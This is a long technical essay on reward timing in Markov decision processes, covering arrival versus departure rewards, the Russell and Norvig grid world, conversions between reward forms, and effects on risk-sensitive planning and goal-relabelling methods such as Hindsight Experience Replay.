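One close choice is at (3,1), where the agent can take a short cut past the −1 or go the long way round. In the lecture slides *Markov Decision Processes*, Chen calculates from the third edition's utilities that Left, the long way, is worth 0.6111 and Up, the short cut, is worth 0.5923. (Chen draws the grid upside down, so his "Down" is Up here.) Hahsler's values are 0.6514 for Left and 0.6325 for Up. Left is better by about 0.019 in both.

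Chen's sum begins with R(S₀), so the agent also receives a reward for the square where it starts, as in the third edition, although he describes R(s) as the reward for "entering" a state, which sounds like arrival reward.

Hahsler also simulated 1,000 runs of two policies. The best policy had an average return of 0.737, and a policy of going up to the top row and then right averaged 0.699. With the third edition's rewards, each completed run would return 0.04 less, so the gap would remain 0.038. Hahsler stopped any run that reached 100 moves, and every run of one randomly chosen policy did so, with a return of −4. Counting 100 departures instead of 100 arrivals also gives −4. These runs would shift by 0.04 only if the program also added the reward for the square where the run stopped, even though that square isn't terminal.

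#### A mixture that passes a casual check

Hahsler's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, combine the third edition's Bellman equation with the value 0.7453 for the start square, which belongs to the fourth edition's rewards. A student who tests the equation at the start square will find nothing wrong:

−0.04 + 0.8 × 0.8016 + 0.1 × 0.6953 + 0.1 × 0.7453 = 0.7453.

The equation works there because the agent can reach only ordinary squares in one move, so it makes no difference whether the −0.04 for a move belongs to the square the agent leaves or the one it enters. The mismatch appears next to an exit. At (3,3), the value under the fourth edition's rewards is 0.9578, but the same equation gives 0.9258 if the +1 square has the value 1, and 0.852 if it has the value 0. In the second case, 0.852 is the value of going Left, away from the exit, because going Right towards it is worth only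 0.1258. A check of a converted program should therefore include a square from which the agent can end the episode in one move.

Readers of the fourth edition can also find the older convention in the textbook's online exercises for *Making Complex Decisions*, which still give rewards as R(s).

#### The reward ranges

Russell and Norvig also replace the −0.04 with other numbers, r, and ask how the best policy changes. *Making Complex Decisions* gives these ranges in the third edition:

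- At r ≤ −1.6284 the agent heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1.
- From −0.4278 to −0.0850 it takes the shortest route to the +1 and accepts the risk of falling into the −1.
- Between −0.0221 and 0 it takes no risks, even if that means bumping into walls many times.
- Above 0 it avoids both exits.

The proof above still works with r in place of −0.04, so the same actions are best under both editions' rewards for every r. The boundaries between the ranges must therefore be the same. If the editions print different ranges, the change from state rewards to transition rewards can't be the cause.

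Two of the third edition's boundaries are slightly wrong, which could be a cause. At (4,1), directly below the −1, the agent can go Up into the −1 or Left to (3,1) and on towards the +1. Going Up leads to the −1 with probability 0.8 and to (3,1) with probability 0.1. Going Left swaps those two probabilities, and either way the agent stays put with probability 0.1. Left is therefore better as long as (3,1) is worth more than −1. Solving the Bellman equations at the printed boundary of r = −0.4278 gives (3,1) a value of about −0.905, so the agent should still go Left there. The best action changes to Up at about r = −0.4526.

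The boundary at −1.6284 has a similar problem. At r = −1.64, going Up from (3,2) is worth −3.066 and going into the −1 is worth −3.075, so Up is still slightly better, although the printed range has the agent already heading into the −1. The switch comes at about −1.6497. The same calculation confirms the other two boundaries, −0.0850 and −0.0221. An edition with corrected figures would differ from the third edition whichever timing it used.

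### A pit one move away

Plain departure reward would change the best policy in this grid. With γ = 1, each move would give a reward of −0.04 and the terminal squares would give nothing, so the agent would take whichever exit it could reach in the fewest moves on average. From the start square, the −1 is four moves away and the +1 is five. The third edition's policy for very negative r is the same, because the penalty for each move then matters far more than the difference between the exits.

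A smaller example without slips shows the reversal in exact numbers. The agent is one move from a pit on one side and three moves from a goal on the other. Both are terminal. The reward is −1 for the pit, +1 for the goal, and −0.04 for every other cell, with γ = 0.9. The agent can also wait forever.

| Rule | Pit | Goal | Wait forever | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival reward | −1 | −0.04 − 0.036 + 0.81 = 0.734 | −0.4 | Goal |
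| Departure reward | −0.04 | −0.04 − 0.036 − 0.0324 = −0.108 | −0.4 | Pit |
| Departure reward with final payment | −0.04 − 0.9 = −0.94 | −0.108 + 0.729 = 0.621 | −0.4 | Goal |

The pit is the worst of the three options under arrival reward, worse even than waiting forever, but the best under plain departure reward.

The formula for episodes explains the reversal. Under arrival reward, the goal leads the pit by 1.734. Switching to departure reward multiplies this lead by 0.9, leaving 1.561, and then removes the final reward terms, which are 0.729 for the goal and −0.9 for the pit. Removing them lowers the goal's lead by 1.629, so the pit comes out ahead by 0.068.

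A larger penalty on the pit doesn't help. The agent never receives it, so a pit with −1,000 has the same departure return of −0.04. Nor does a discount factor closer to 1. With −0.04 on every ordinary cell, a run of T moves has the departure return

−0.04(1 + γ + ... + γᵀ⁻¹),

which falls with every extra move for any positive γ. The agent always prefers the nearest exit. If the ordinary cells carried +0.04 instead, it would prefer never to finish, and if they carried 0, all its options would be equally good.

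The error can also go unnoticed. Suppose the goal is one move away and the pit is three. Departure reward then gives −0.04 for the goal and −0.108 for the pit, so the agent walks to the goal as intended, but only because it is closer. A test in which the good exit is also the nearest can't show whether the program ever delivers the exit's reward. Putting the bad exit closer, as in the table, exposes the problem.

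The designer can restore the lost reward by giving a final reward, as in Russell and Norvig's third edition, or by attaching the reward to the transition into the exit, as in their fourth. *Decision Processes*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook, also uses the transition, rewarding the agent for entering a stopping state where all later rewards are zero. In Berkeley's grid world, the agent instead takes an extra exit action to collect the reward.

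A reward given through an exit action or at the end of the episode comes one step later than a reward given on arrival. In the pit example, this delay does not change the best policy, because the goal is still better by a wide margin. When the options are closer in value, the delay alone can change which policy is best.

### Two prizes and a step cost

An agent can walk to a prize of 7.1, one move away, or to a prize of 10, two moves away. Either prize ends the episode. Every move costs c = 2, including the last one, and γ = 0.9. If the agent gets the prize on arrival, the returns are

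- near prize: −2 + 7.1 = 5.1
- far prize: −2 + 0.9 × (−2 + 10) = 5.2.

If the costs stay where they are and the prize comes one step later, the returns are

- near prize: −2 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 4.39
- far prize: −2 − 1.8 + 0.81 × 10 = 4.30.

The program delivers both prizes in full, but the agent now prefers the near one. The delay reduces the discounted value of each prize by 10% but doesn't change the penalty for each move, so the penalty for the extra move to the far prize is now larger relative to the value of the prizes.

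#### The condition for a reversal

Call the prizes R_near and R_far. When the agent gets the prize on arrival, the far prize is better if

−c − γc + γR_far > −c + R_near,

which simplifies to

γR_far − R_near > γc.

The left-hand side is the advantage of the far prize before costs, and the right-hand side is the discounted cost of the second move. With the prize one step later, the near prize is better if

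−c + γR_near > −c − γc + γ²R_far.

Cancelling −c and dividing by γ gives

γR_far − R_near < c.

The delay therefore changes the agent's choice from the far prize to the near one exactly when

γc < γR_far − R_near < c.

In the example, γR_far − R_near is 9 − 7.1 = 1.9, which lies between 1.8 and 2. With a far prize of 10, the timing changes the best policy only if the near prize is between 7.0 and 7.2. Below 7.0 the agent chooses the far prize under both timings, and above 7.2 it chooses the near one. The two prizes tie at 7.2 when paid on arrival and at 7.0 when paid a step later.

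The distance to the near prize makes no difference, as long as both routes get longer by the same number of moves. The number of extra moves does. If the far prize is k moves further away than the near one, c in the condition becomes

C = c(1 + γ + ... + γᵏ⁻¹),

and the reversal happens when γᵏR_far − R_near lies between γC and C. For k = 5, with the same cost and discount factor, C is about 8.19 and the interval runs from 7.37 to 8.19. This is about four times as wide as the interval for one extra move, so choices between exits at very different distances are more sensitive to the delay.

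A reward for moving reverses the direction of the effect. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, each move earns 2, and the prizes are 10.9 one move away and 10 two moves away. If the prizes are paid on arrival, the near one gives a total of 2 + 10.9 = 12.9 and the far one gives 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. If they are paid one step later, the totals are 11.81 and 11.90, so the far prize becomes the better choice. The delay discounts the prizes but not the rewards for moving, which favors the longer route because it has more moves.

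#### Without step costs

If moves carry no penalty, delivering both prizes one step later can't change their ranking. Suppose the prizes are m and n moves away. Their returns are γᵐ⁻¹R_near and γⁿ⁻¹R_far if delivered on arrival, and γᵐR_near and γⁿR_far if delivered one step later. The delay multiplies both returns by γ, so their order stays the same. For example, with γ = 0.9, a prize of 7.1 one move away and a prize of 10 two moves away have returns of 7.1 and 9 on arrival, and 6.39 and 8.1 one step later.

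The argument extends to any number of prizes and to moves with uncertain results, because it applies to every run separately. It also holds for negative prizes, because a run that never reaches a prize has a return of 0 under both timings. In the condition above, setting c = 0 makes both ends of the interval 0, so no reversal is possible. Setting γ = 1 also makes the two ends equal, because a one-step delay then doesn't change a prize's discounted value.

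#### Why the two editions escape the problem

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's book gives the terminal reward one step later than the fourth, and ordinary squares carry a penalty in both. The same reversal cannot happen here, because the last move carries a penalty only in the third edition. In the fourth, the move into a terminal square earns +1 or −1 with no penalty, so a run of T moves includes T − 1 penalties, compared with T in the third. The extra penalty is for the start square and is the same for every policy. All the other penalties come one step later in the third edition, as the terminal reward does.

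The two prizes show the difference when the ordinary cells carry −2 and the prize cells carry 7.1 and 10:

| What the agent receives | Near prize | Far prize | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on every move, prize on arrival | 5.1 | 5.2 | Far |
| Cost on every move, prize one step later | 4.39 | 4.30 | Near |
| Cost on every move except the last, prize on arrival | 7.1 | −2 + 9 = 7.0 | Near |

The middle row uses the third edition's rule, departure reward with the final state's reward included. The bottom row uses the fourth edition's rule, arrival reward. Both give the same best policy, and their returns satisfy the relation from the grid: −2 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 4.39 and −2 + 0.9 × 7.0 = 4.30. The top row follows neither rule, because it combines a penalty on every move with a prize on arrival.

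This matters to someone converting a third-edition problem to rewards on transitions. The correct conversion replaces the cost on the last move with the terminal reward. If the designer instead applies the usual cost to every move and adds the terminal reward on the last one, the return at γ = 1 is the same as in the third edition. For example, a run of 10 moves to the +1 has a total of −0.40 + 1 = 0.60. With discounting, though, this second conversion can change the best policy. A designer who wants to include the cost of the last move can keep the top row's rule, but this defines a different task.

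#### How much the wrong choice costs

Suppose the designer wants the top row's task, but a program delays the prize by accident. The agent then gets 5.1 when it could have had 5.2. In general, a reversal reduces what the agent gets by γR_far − R_near − γc. The condition keeps this loss below c − γc, which is 0.2 in this example. With more extra moves the loss can be larger, but it stays below c, the penalty for a single move. In the pit example, the agent gets −1 when it could have had 0.734, and the loss has no limit because it grows with the pit's penalty, which the program fails to deliver.

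## Converting between rewards on states, actions and transitions

Arrival reward depends on the next state. Many algorithms and proofs require a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook uses rewards on states alone. To use any of these, a designer has to convert the arrival reward. The simplest conversion is to average the reward over the possible next states. This preserves every expected return, but the converted reward is valid only for the transition probabilities used in the average, and the returns have a different spread around their mean.

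### Averaging over the next state

An agent that takes action a in state s doesn't know where it will land, but the model gives the probability of each next state. The average arrival reward is

r̄(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) r(s′).

In the 4×3 grid, an agent at (3,3) that goes Right reaches the +1 exit with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2 it slips and either stays where it is or drops to (3,2), receiving −0.04 in both cases. So r̄ for this move is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.04) = 0.792. The corridor is deterministic, so averaging leaves the rewards unchanged at 10 for stepping right from C and −1 for waiting in C.

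Replacing r(s′) with r̄(s, a) leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, and therefore the best policy too, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The conversion needs no correction for timing, since both rewards belong to the same transition and have the same weight in the return. It also works in episodic tasks, because the terminal state's reward is assigned to the last action and the agent receives it before the episode ends. The agent would not receive that reward if r(s) were paid on departure.

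The drawback is that r̄ depends on the transition probabilities. If the agent in the grid slipped to each side with probability 0.2, the move Right from (3,3) would have an average reward of 0.6 − 0.016 = 0.584, even though the numbers on the squares would be unchanged. Batra (2026) points out in *From Optimal Actions to World Models* that, in general, the same transition reward function gives different state-action rewards under different transition probabilities.

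A designer who changes the transition probabilities and forgets to recompute r̄ can get the wrong policy. Suppose a gamble leads to a cell worth 10 with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a cell worth 0, while a safe action always leads to a cell worth 4. All three cells end the episode. The average reward r̄ is 5 for the gamble and 4 for the safe action, so the agent gambles. If the chance of success falls to 0.3, the gamble's average falls to 3, but the stored table still has 5, so the agent keeps gambling. A program that learns from the rewards it receives doesn't have this problem, because its estimates move towards the new average.

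### Splitting each move into two half-steps

Russell and Norvig set this kind of conversion as an exercise (AIMA-exercises, *Exercise 17.6*). Students first write the Bellman equations for R(s, a) and R(s, a, s′). They then convert a process with R(s, a, s′) into one with R(s, a) whose optimal policies "correspond exactly" to those of the original, and do the same from R(s, a) to R(s).

Averaging over s′ is enough to convert R(s, a, s′) to R(s, a). Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, instead adds an intermediate state for every transition. Taking action a in state s leads to the intermediate state for (s, a, s′) with probability P(s′ | s, a). The only action available there always leads to s′. Ordinary states give no reward, and the agent receives the transition's reward when it leaves the intermediate state.

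Each original move now takes two steps. Busa gives each of them the discount √γ, so that s′ still has the discount √γ × √γ = γ. But the reward now comes with the second half-step, at weight √γ, where it used to have weight 1. Busa therefore multiplies it by γ^(−1/2), which is 1/√γ. In the Bellman equation everything cancels as it should:

U(s) = max over a of √γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [γ^(−1/2) R(s, a, s′) + √γ U(s′)]

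= max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γU(s′)].

For the corridor with arrival rewards and γ = 0.9, √γ is about 0.949. The intermediate states on the way to B and C each have a reward of −1.054, and the one on the way to D has a reward of 10.54. Their discount weights are 0.949, 0.854 and 0.768, so the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, the same as the arrival return. Under departure reward, the agent still collects the goal's reward before the episode ends, because the reward is on an intermediate state that isn't terminal.

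The factor γ^(−1/2) only corrects for when the reward is delivered. If the agent received the reward on entering the intermediate state, it would collect it on the first half-step, at weight 1, and no factor would be needed.

#### Leaving the correction out

Without the factor, every reward shrinks by the same 5% at γ = 0.9, so the return from A falls from 6.2 to 5.88 but the best policy stays the same. The exercise asks only about optimal policies, so it doesn't require the factor, though a program that compares the new values with the old ones does.

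The omission can change which choice is best when only some of the rewards move to intermediate states. Suppose the ordinary states keep a reward of −2 per move, and only the prizes move to intermediate states. The prizes are 7.15, one move away, and 10, two moves away. Without the extra half step of discounting on the prizes, the returns are 5.15 and 5.2, so the far prize is better. With it, they are 4.78 and 4.74, so the near prize is better. The earlier example with two prizes showed the same reversal with a delay of a whole move.

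Forgetting to change the discount does more harm. If every half-step keeps γ = 0.9, a full move has a discount of 0.81. With no step costs, and ignoring a discount factor common to both, a prize of 8.5 one move away should be worth 8.5, and a prize of 10 two moves away should be worth 9. The wrong discount reduces the value of the farther prize to 8.1, which makes the nearer one the better choice. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant cannot correct this, because the error grows with the length of the route.

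#### From actions to states

For the last part of the exercise, Busa says only that the principle is the same. In fact, the construction already makes rewards depend only on the state, because each intermediate state has a single action and every ordinary state has a reward of 0.

If the original reward is R(s, a), the conversion needs fewer extra states, one for each state-action pair. The agent enters the intermediate state for (s, a) with certainty, then moves randomly to s′ on the second half-step. The intermediate state has reward γ^(−1/2)R(s, a). The 4×3 grid has nine ordinary squares with four actions each, so it needs 36 extra states.

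Adding intermediate states produces a larger process than averaging does. But with one intermediate state per transition, the rewards don't depend on the transition probabilities, so they stay the same when the probabilities change. Each run in the old process also matches one in the new process with the same probability and return, whereas averaging preserves only the mean return.

### When the mean isn't enough

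Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, study what averaging does when the agent cares about risk. Value-at-risk is a measure from finance that concerns the chance of a loss beyond some threshold within a given period. Ma and Yu pose the problem in two ways. The agent can fix a target for its total reward and maximise the probability of reaching it, or fix a probability and look for the highest target it can reach with that probability. (What they call a "state-based" reward depends on the state and the action.)

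One example is a shop with room for two units of stock, which starts empty and runs for two periods. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, and each unit sells for 8. Customers want no units with probability 0.25, one with probability 0.5 and two with probability 0.25. Each unit left at the end is worth 1. The reward depends on the next state because the next stock level shows how many units the shop has sold.

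Ordering two units for the empty shop costs 8. The reward for the period is −8 if nothing sells, 0 if one unit sells and 8 if both do, and the average is 0. Under both reward functions, the policy with the highest expected total orders two units when the shop is empty and nothing otherwise. Its totals have these probabilities:

| Total reward | Actual rewards | Averaged rewards |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.0625 | 0 |
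| 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 |
| 9 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0 |

Both columns have a mean of 5.625. (Ma and Yu print 6.5625, which doesn't follow from their parameters.) The averaged model leaves out the loss of 6 and the gain of 16, and it assigns totals to the wrong runs. Its best total, 10, comes from the run in which the shop sells nothing in either period and actually loses 6, because the model counts average sales and then adds the value of the unsold stock.

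A shop that plans with the actual rewards can reach a total of at least 9 with probability 0.3125. With averaged rewards, the best probability appears to be 0.1875, all from runs where nothing sells in the first period. Those runs can't actually reach 9, because the shop is 8 down and its two units bring in at most 16. For a target of 7.5, the best probabilities are 0.6875 with the actual rewards and 0.25 with the averaged ones.

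To maximize its probability of reaching 9, the shop also has to keep track of its running total. If it has sold one unit and has a total of 0, it should order another and hope to sell two, even though not ordering has the higher expected reward. Ma and Yu handle this with an existing method that adds the running total to the state and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the agent has reached its target. The method doesn't correct the error caused by averaging, because a running total of averaged rewards is also wrong.

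The difference doesn't disappear over many periods. Ma and Yu also used a normal approximation to estimate the distribution for a similar shop over 500 periods. At a target of about 1,600, the probabilities under the two reward functions differed by about 0.2.

#### Turning transitions into states

Ma and Yu's method for long periods requires a reward on the current state, so they propose a conversion that keeps the whole distribution. It takes a process with a fixed policy and makes each pair of consecutive states into a new state.

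1. The new state (x, y) stands for the move from x to y, and its reward is the reward of that move, r(x, y).
2. From (x, y), the process goes to (y, z) with the probability that the old process moves from y to z.
3. The new process starts in (x, y) with the probability that the old one starts in x and then moves to y.
4. It makes one move fewer than the old process, so a run of N moves becomes a run of N − 1.
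5. The final payment in (x, y) is r(x, y) plus whatever the old process pays for ending in y.

Each old run x₀, x₁, ..., x_N becomes the run (x₀, x₁), (x₁, x₂), ..., (x_{N−1}, x_N), with the same probability and the same total reward. In the shop, the stock levels 0, 1, 0 become the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first pair has a reward of 0, and the second has a reward of 8 for the unit sold plus 0 for leftover stock.

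The process never leaves the last pair, so plain departure reward would omit the reward for the last move. Step 5 prevents this, so the conversion is a case of departure reward with final payment.

They add up rewards without discounting. With γ below 1, the move rewards would need no extra factor, because the pair for the first move has weight 1, as the first move does. The original reward for ending in y would have to be multiplied by γ, because it comes one step earlier in the shorter run.

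Ma and Yu note that the conversion also works before the designer has chosen a policy, but the starting probabilities then depend on the policy, because the first pair already includes the result of the first action. The new state must also record the action if the reward depends on it. For example, an empty shop can end the first period with one unit after ordering one, for a reward of −6, or after ordering two, for a reward of 0.

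In an endless task, switching between departure and arrival reward preserves more about the distribution of returns than averaging does. The departure return *D* and the arrival return *A* satisfy *D* = r(s₀) + γ*A* on every run, so from a fixed start state, the distribution of *D* is that of *A* scaled by γ and shifted by r(s₀). An agent that maximises its chance of an arrival return of at least 9 should therefore act exactly like one that maximises its chance of a departure return of at least r(s₀) + 9γ.

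### What optimal actions reveal about the dynamics

Averaging mixes the reward with the transition probabilities. Batra's paper is about the reverse question of how much an observer could learn about the transition probabilities from optimal actions alone. For every possible reward of a given form, the observer sees which actions are optimal in each state, but sees no values. The tasks never end, and they have finitely many states and γ strictly between 0 and 1. Two sets of transition probabilities, P and K, are equivalent for a form of reward if they have the same optimal actions in every state for every reward of that form.

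Batra proves that if P and K are equivalent for transition rewards r(s, a, s′), they are also equivalent for state-action rewards r(s, a), and that equivalence for state-action rewards implies equivalence for state rewards r(s). Batra also proves that neither implication holds in reverse, so transition rewards distinguish the most pairs P and K, and state rewards the fewest.

#### State rewards

One of Batra's examples has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b. The probabilities of moving to state 1 are as follows.

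| Current state | P, action a | P, action b | K, action a | K, action b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Under both P and K, action b is more likely than action a to lead to state 1 from every state. With a state reward, b is therefore best if state 1 has the higher reward, and a is best if state 0 does. For any given state reward, the best actions are the same under P and K.

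A penalty on one of the actions can make the optimal policy differ between P and K. Suppose state 1 has reward 1, state 0 has reward 0, action b has a penalty of 0.2, and γ = 0.9. Under P, action b raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.4 from state 0 but by only 0.2 from state 1, so the agent should take it only in state 0. Under K, the increases are 0.1 and 0.3, so the agent should take it only in state 1.

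The proof for state rewards uses the fact that r(s) is the same for every action in s, so it cancels when the agent compares actions. Each policy is optimal exactly when the rewards satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. Transition probabilities P and K are equivalent exactly when each deterministic policy is optimal for the same set of state rewards under P as under K. This condition can be checked in finitely many steps, but Batra leaves open how to describe all the transition probabilities equivalent to a given P.

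#### State-action rewards

Batra's main theorem does give such a description for state-action rewards. P and K have the same optimal actions for every state-action reward exactly when they have the same advantages for every deterministic policy and every such reward. An action's advantage is how much more the agent gains by taking that action once and then following a policy than by following the policy from the start.

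Even so, P and K can differ. They are equivalent exactly when one invertible matrix L, with rows that each add up to 1, connects them through

K(s, a) = [P(s, a) + (1/γ)(L − I)ₛ] L⁻¹.

Here K(s, a) and P(s, a) are rows of probabilities for the next state, I is the identity matrix, and the subscript s denotes row s. The same L converts every value function under P into the corresponding value function under K. The following pair satisfies the formula at γ = 0.8. The entries are again probabilities of moving to state 1.

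| Current state | P, action a | P, action b | K, action a | K, action b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Switching from a to b raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.25 under P and by 0.3 under K. The difference in value between the two states is 5/6 as large under K, and 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.25, so the gain from switching is the same under both. If all probabilities are positive and each of n states has m actions, the equivalent probabilities near P form a family with n(n − 1) dimensions out of a possible mn(n − 1). This is 1/m of the total, so a smaller share of the dynamics stays hidden when there are more actions.

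The proof needs a reward that makes all actions equally good under P. Batra picks any numbers v(s) and sets

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

If K is equivalent to P, all actions must tie under K as well, and comparing the value equations under P and K gives L. The reward is a potential-based shaping reward with Φ = −v, averaged over the next state using P's probabilities. Before averaging, v(s) − γv(s′) makes all actions tie under any transition probabilities, so it can't distinguish P from K. After averaging, the tie generally breaks under other probabilities. The proof relies on the average becoming stale when the probabilities change, which was a source of error in the gamble above. An appendix shows that the ties aren't essential, since a tiny bonus for one policy's actions makes that policy the only optimal one.

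#### Transition rewards

A transition reward can test one row of probabilities. In the last table, suppose action a in state 0 earns −1 if it leads back to state 0 and 3 if it leads to state 1, and everything else earns 0. Under P, the expected reward of a in state 0 is −0.75 + 0.75 = 0, so all actions tie. Under K, it is −0.65 + 1.05 = 0.4, so a is strictly better than b in state 0. Batra's proof constructs a test like this for any two rows that differ. The test needs a second action for comparison and a reward that depends on the next state. Transition rewards therefore reveal every row in states with at least two actions.

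If a state has only one action, its transition probabilities can be impossible to infer from the agent's behaviour, but only if a reward for visiting that state never changes any optimal action. In Batra's example, state 1 has a single action, and both actions in state 0 lead to either state with probability 0.5. The agent's choices never affect where it goes, so its behaviour can't reveal the transition probabilities from state 1. But if at least one state offers a choice of actions, transition rewards identify almost every set of strictly positive probabilities.

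These results assume perfect information. An observer who sees the agent act in only a few tasks knows much less, and Batra lists finite sets of rewards as an open problem.

### Whether r(s′) adds anything to r(s)

In an endless task, arrival reward reveals exactly as much as r(s), even though it depends on the next state, because the two timings have the same optimal actions whatever the transition probabilities. So if no state reward delivered on departure can distinguish P from K, none delivered on arrival can either. In Batra's first table, with arrival reward as with departure reward, b is optimal under both P and K whenever state 1 has the higher reward.

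Adding an arrival reward g(s′) to a state-action reward doesn't make it more expressive either. Shaping with Φ = −g/γ turns r(s, a) + g(s′) into r(s, a) + g(s)/γ, which is another state-action reward. Transition rewards are more expressive because they let the reward for reaching s′ vary with s and a.

In an episode that terminates, an arrival reward r(s′) can distinguish between actions that a departure reward r(s) cannot. One step before the end, every action earns the same departure reward, whatever the transition probabilities. If the arrival reward differs between two terminal states, the action more likely to reach the better one has the higher expected reward.

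### Treating the three forms as one

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* allows all three forms and states most of its results for reward functions in general. Its main negative result is that some tasks have no suitable reward function. If the task is to make certain policies better than all others, or to put policies in a certain order, treating the three forms as one is justified because the environment is fixed and only expected returns count. Averaging a transition reward over next states then gives a state-action reward that does the same job. So if no r(s, a) can express such a task, no reward on states or transitions can either.

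The paper also considers tasks that rank individual runs by their returns. Averaging isn't enough for these, because it preserves only the mean. Suppose actions a and b both lead at random to state x or state y, which each have only one action. The task is to rank the runs "a, then x" and "b, then y" above "a, then y" and "b, then x". No state-action reward can do this, because the two preferred runs together contain the same rewards as the other two. A transition reward can, if it is 1 when a leads to x or b leads to y, and 0 otherwise.

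The form of the reward also matters in two of the paper's other proofs. One concerns a pair of endless environments with the same states and actions. In one, action a₁ keeps the agent in its current state, s₁ or s₂, and a₂ moves it to the other state. In the other, these effects are swapped. The task is to take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. A state reward must favour s₁ in the first environment and s₂ in the second, so no single state reward works in both. Timing makes no difference because the tasks never end. However, a state-action reward of 1 for a₁ in s₁ and for a₂ in s₂, and 0 otherwise, expresses the task in both environments. The paper proves its result only for state rewards and conjectures that similar cases exist for the other forms.

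The other proof also depends on timing. It shows that if rewards can take only finitely many values, deciding whether a suitable reward function exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The proof translates a logic puzzle into an environment with a single decision. Each action leads at random to one of several terminal states, each with a reward of 0 or 1. For every variable in the puzzle, one action leads with equal probability to a state for "true" or a state for "false". The task requires this action to be worth more than 0 and less than 1, so exactly one of the two states must have a reward of 1.

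The problem is defined with R(s′), and the argument depends on this choice. With plain departure reward, terminal states contribute no reward and all actions have the same return, so no assignment of rewards can satisfy the requirements, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. Averaging also fails, because the action for a variable would need a reward of 0.5 and only 0 and 1 are available. Departure reward works for any positive γ if the terminal state's reward is added at the end, because policies then rank the same as under arrival reward.

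## Timing in goal-reaching rewards and visit counts

The simplest reward on a state depends only on whether the agent is at the goal, but an author still has to decide whether to check the state the agent leaves or the state it enters. Some papers use one in a definition and the other in an algorithm or experiment. This mismatch often leaves the best policy unchanged, but it may change the data a learner sees and comparisons between states.

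### A reward of −1 until the goal

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to reach many different goals. Its method, HER, stores each run in memory with its original goal and again with a substitute, such as the state where the run ended. A failed attempt at one goal then serves as a successful attempt at another. The reward is −1 while the agent is away from the goal and 0 when it is there.

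The paper's general definition tests the current state. A function f_g(s) equals 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 otherwise, and the reward is

r_g(s, a) = −[f_g(s) = 0],

where the square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. This is departure reward. The pseudocode gives the same formula as an example, and so does a toy problem in which the agent flips one bit of a string per move and tries to match a target string. For the robot experiments, in which a simulated arm pushes, slides or lifts an object to a target position, the formula is −[f_g(s′) = 0], with s′ the state after the action. This is arrival reward. When the paper later restates its binary reward to compare it with shaped ones, the object's position is again the one in s.

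Suppose the agent starts away from the goal and first reaches it at step T. Under arrival reward, the first T − 1 moves cost 1 each, and the return is

−(1 + γ + ... + γᵀ⁻²) = −(1 − γᵀ⁻¹)/(1 − γ).

Under departure reward, the move into the goal costs 1 as well, which gives

−(1 + γ + ... + γᵀ⁻¹) = −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

The return is the same whether the agent stays at the goal or the episode ends there, because all rewards after reaching the goal are 0. This holds whether the reward depends on the state the agent enters or the one it leaves. With reward on leaving, ending the episode at the goal omits the goal's reward, but that reward is 0.

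That protection disappears if the designer adds 1 to every reward, so that the agent gets 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The returns for T = 3 and γ = 0.9 are as follows.

| Reward | State tested | Agent stays at the goal | Episode ends at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 away, 0 at the goal | next | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| −1 away, 0 at the goal | current | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| 0 away, 1 at the goal | next | 8.1 | 0.81 |
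| 0 away, 1 at the goal | current | 7.29 | 0 |

In the endless version, adding 1 to every reward raises every return by 10, so it can't change the best policy. In the version that ends, rewarding the agent when its current state is the goal gives every policy a return of 0. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) describes this combination as a way to turn the prediction of future states into a reinforcement learning problem. The reward is 1 if the current state equals the goal, and the episode terminates on arrival. If this is read literally, the agent can earn the reward only if it starts at the goal. The paper also equates the resulting value with a scaled probability of being at the goal in the future, which requires visits to continue after the first.

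#### What relabelling needs

HER's training procedure treats the task as continuing after an episode ends. Andrychowicz and colleagues apply γ = 0.98 to every transition, including the last one in an episode, so the learner always adds the estimated value of the next state. They also clip the learning targets to the range from −1/(1 − γ) to 0. The lower limit is −50, the return of an agent that never reaches its goal. Because the task is in effect endless, both reward formulas have the same best policies.

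However, the formulas produce different training data. Suppose a run ends at s_T, and the program stores it again with s_T as the goal. Arrival reward gives the last transition, from s_{T−1} to s_T, a reward of 0, while departure reward gives it −1 because s_{T−1} is not the goal. The run contains no transition out of s_T that could earn a departure reward of 0, so every relabelled departure reward is −1 unless the agent had already been at the goal earlier in the run. A learner trained only on such data can assign −50 to every state and action with zero error, since −1 + 0.98 × (−50) = −50.

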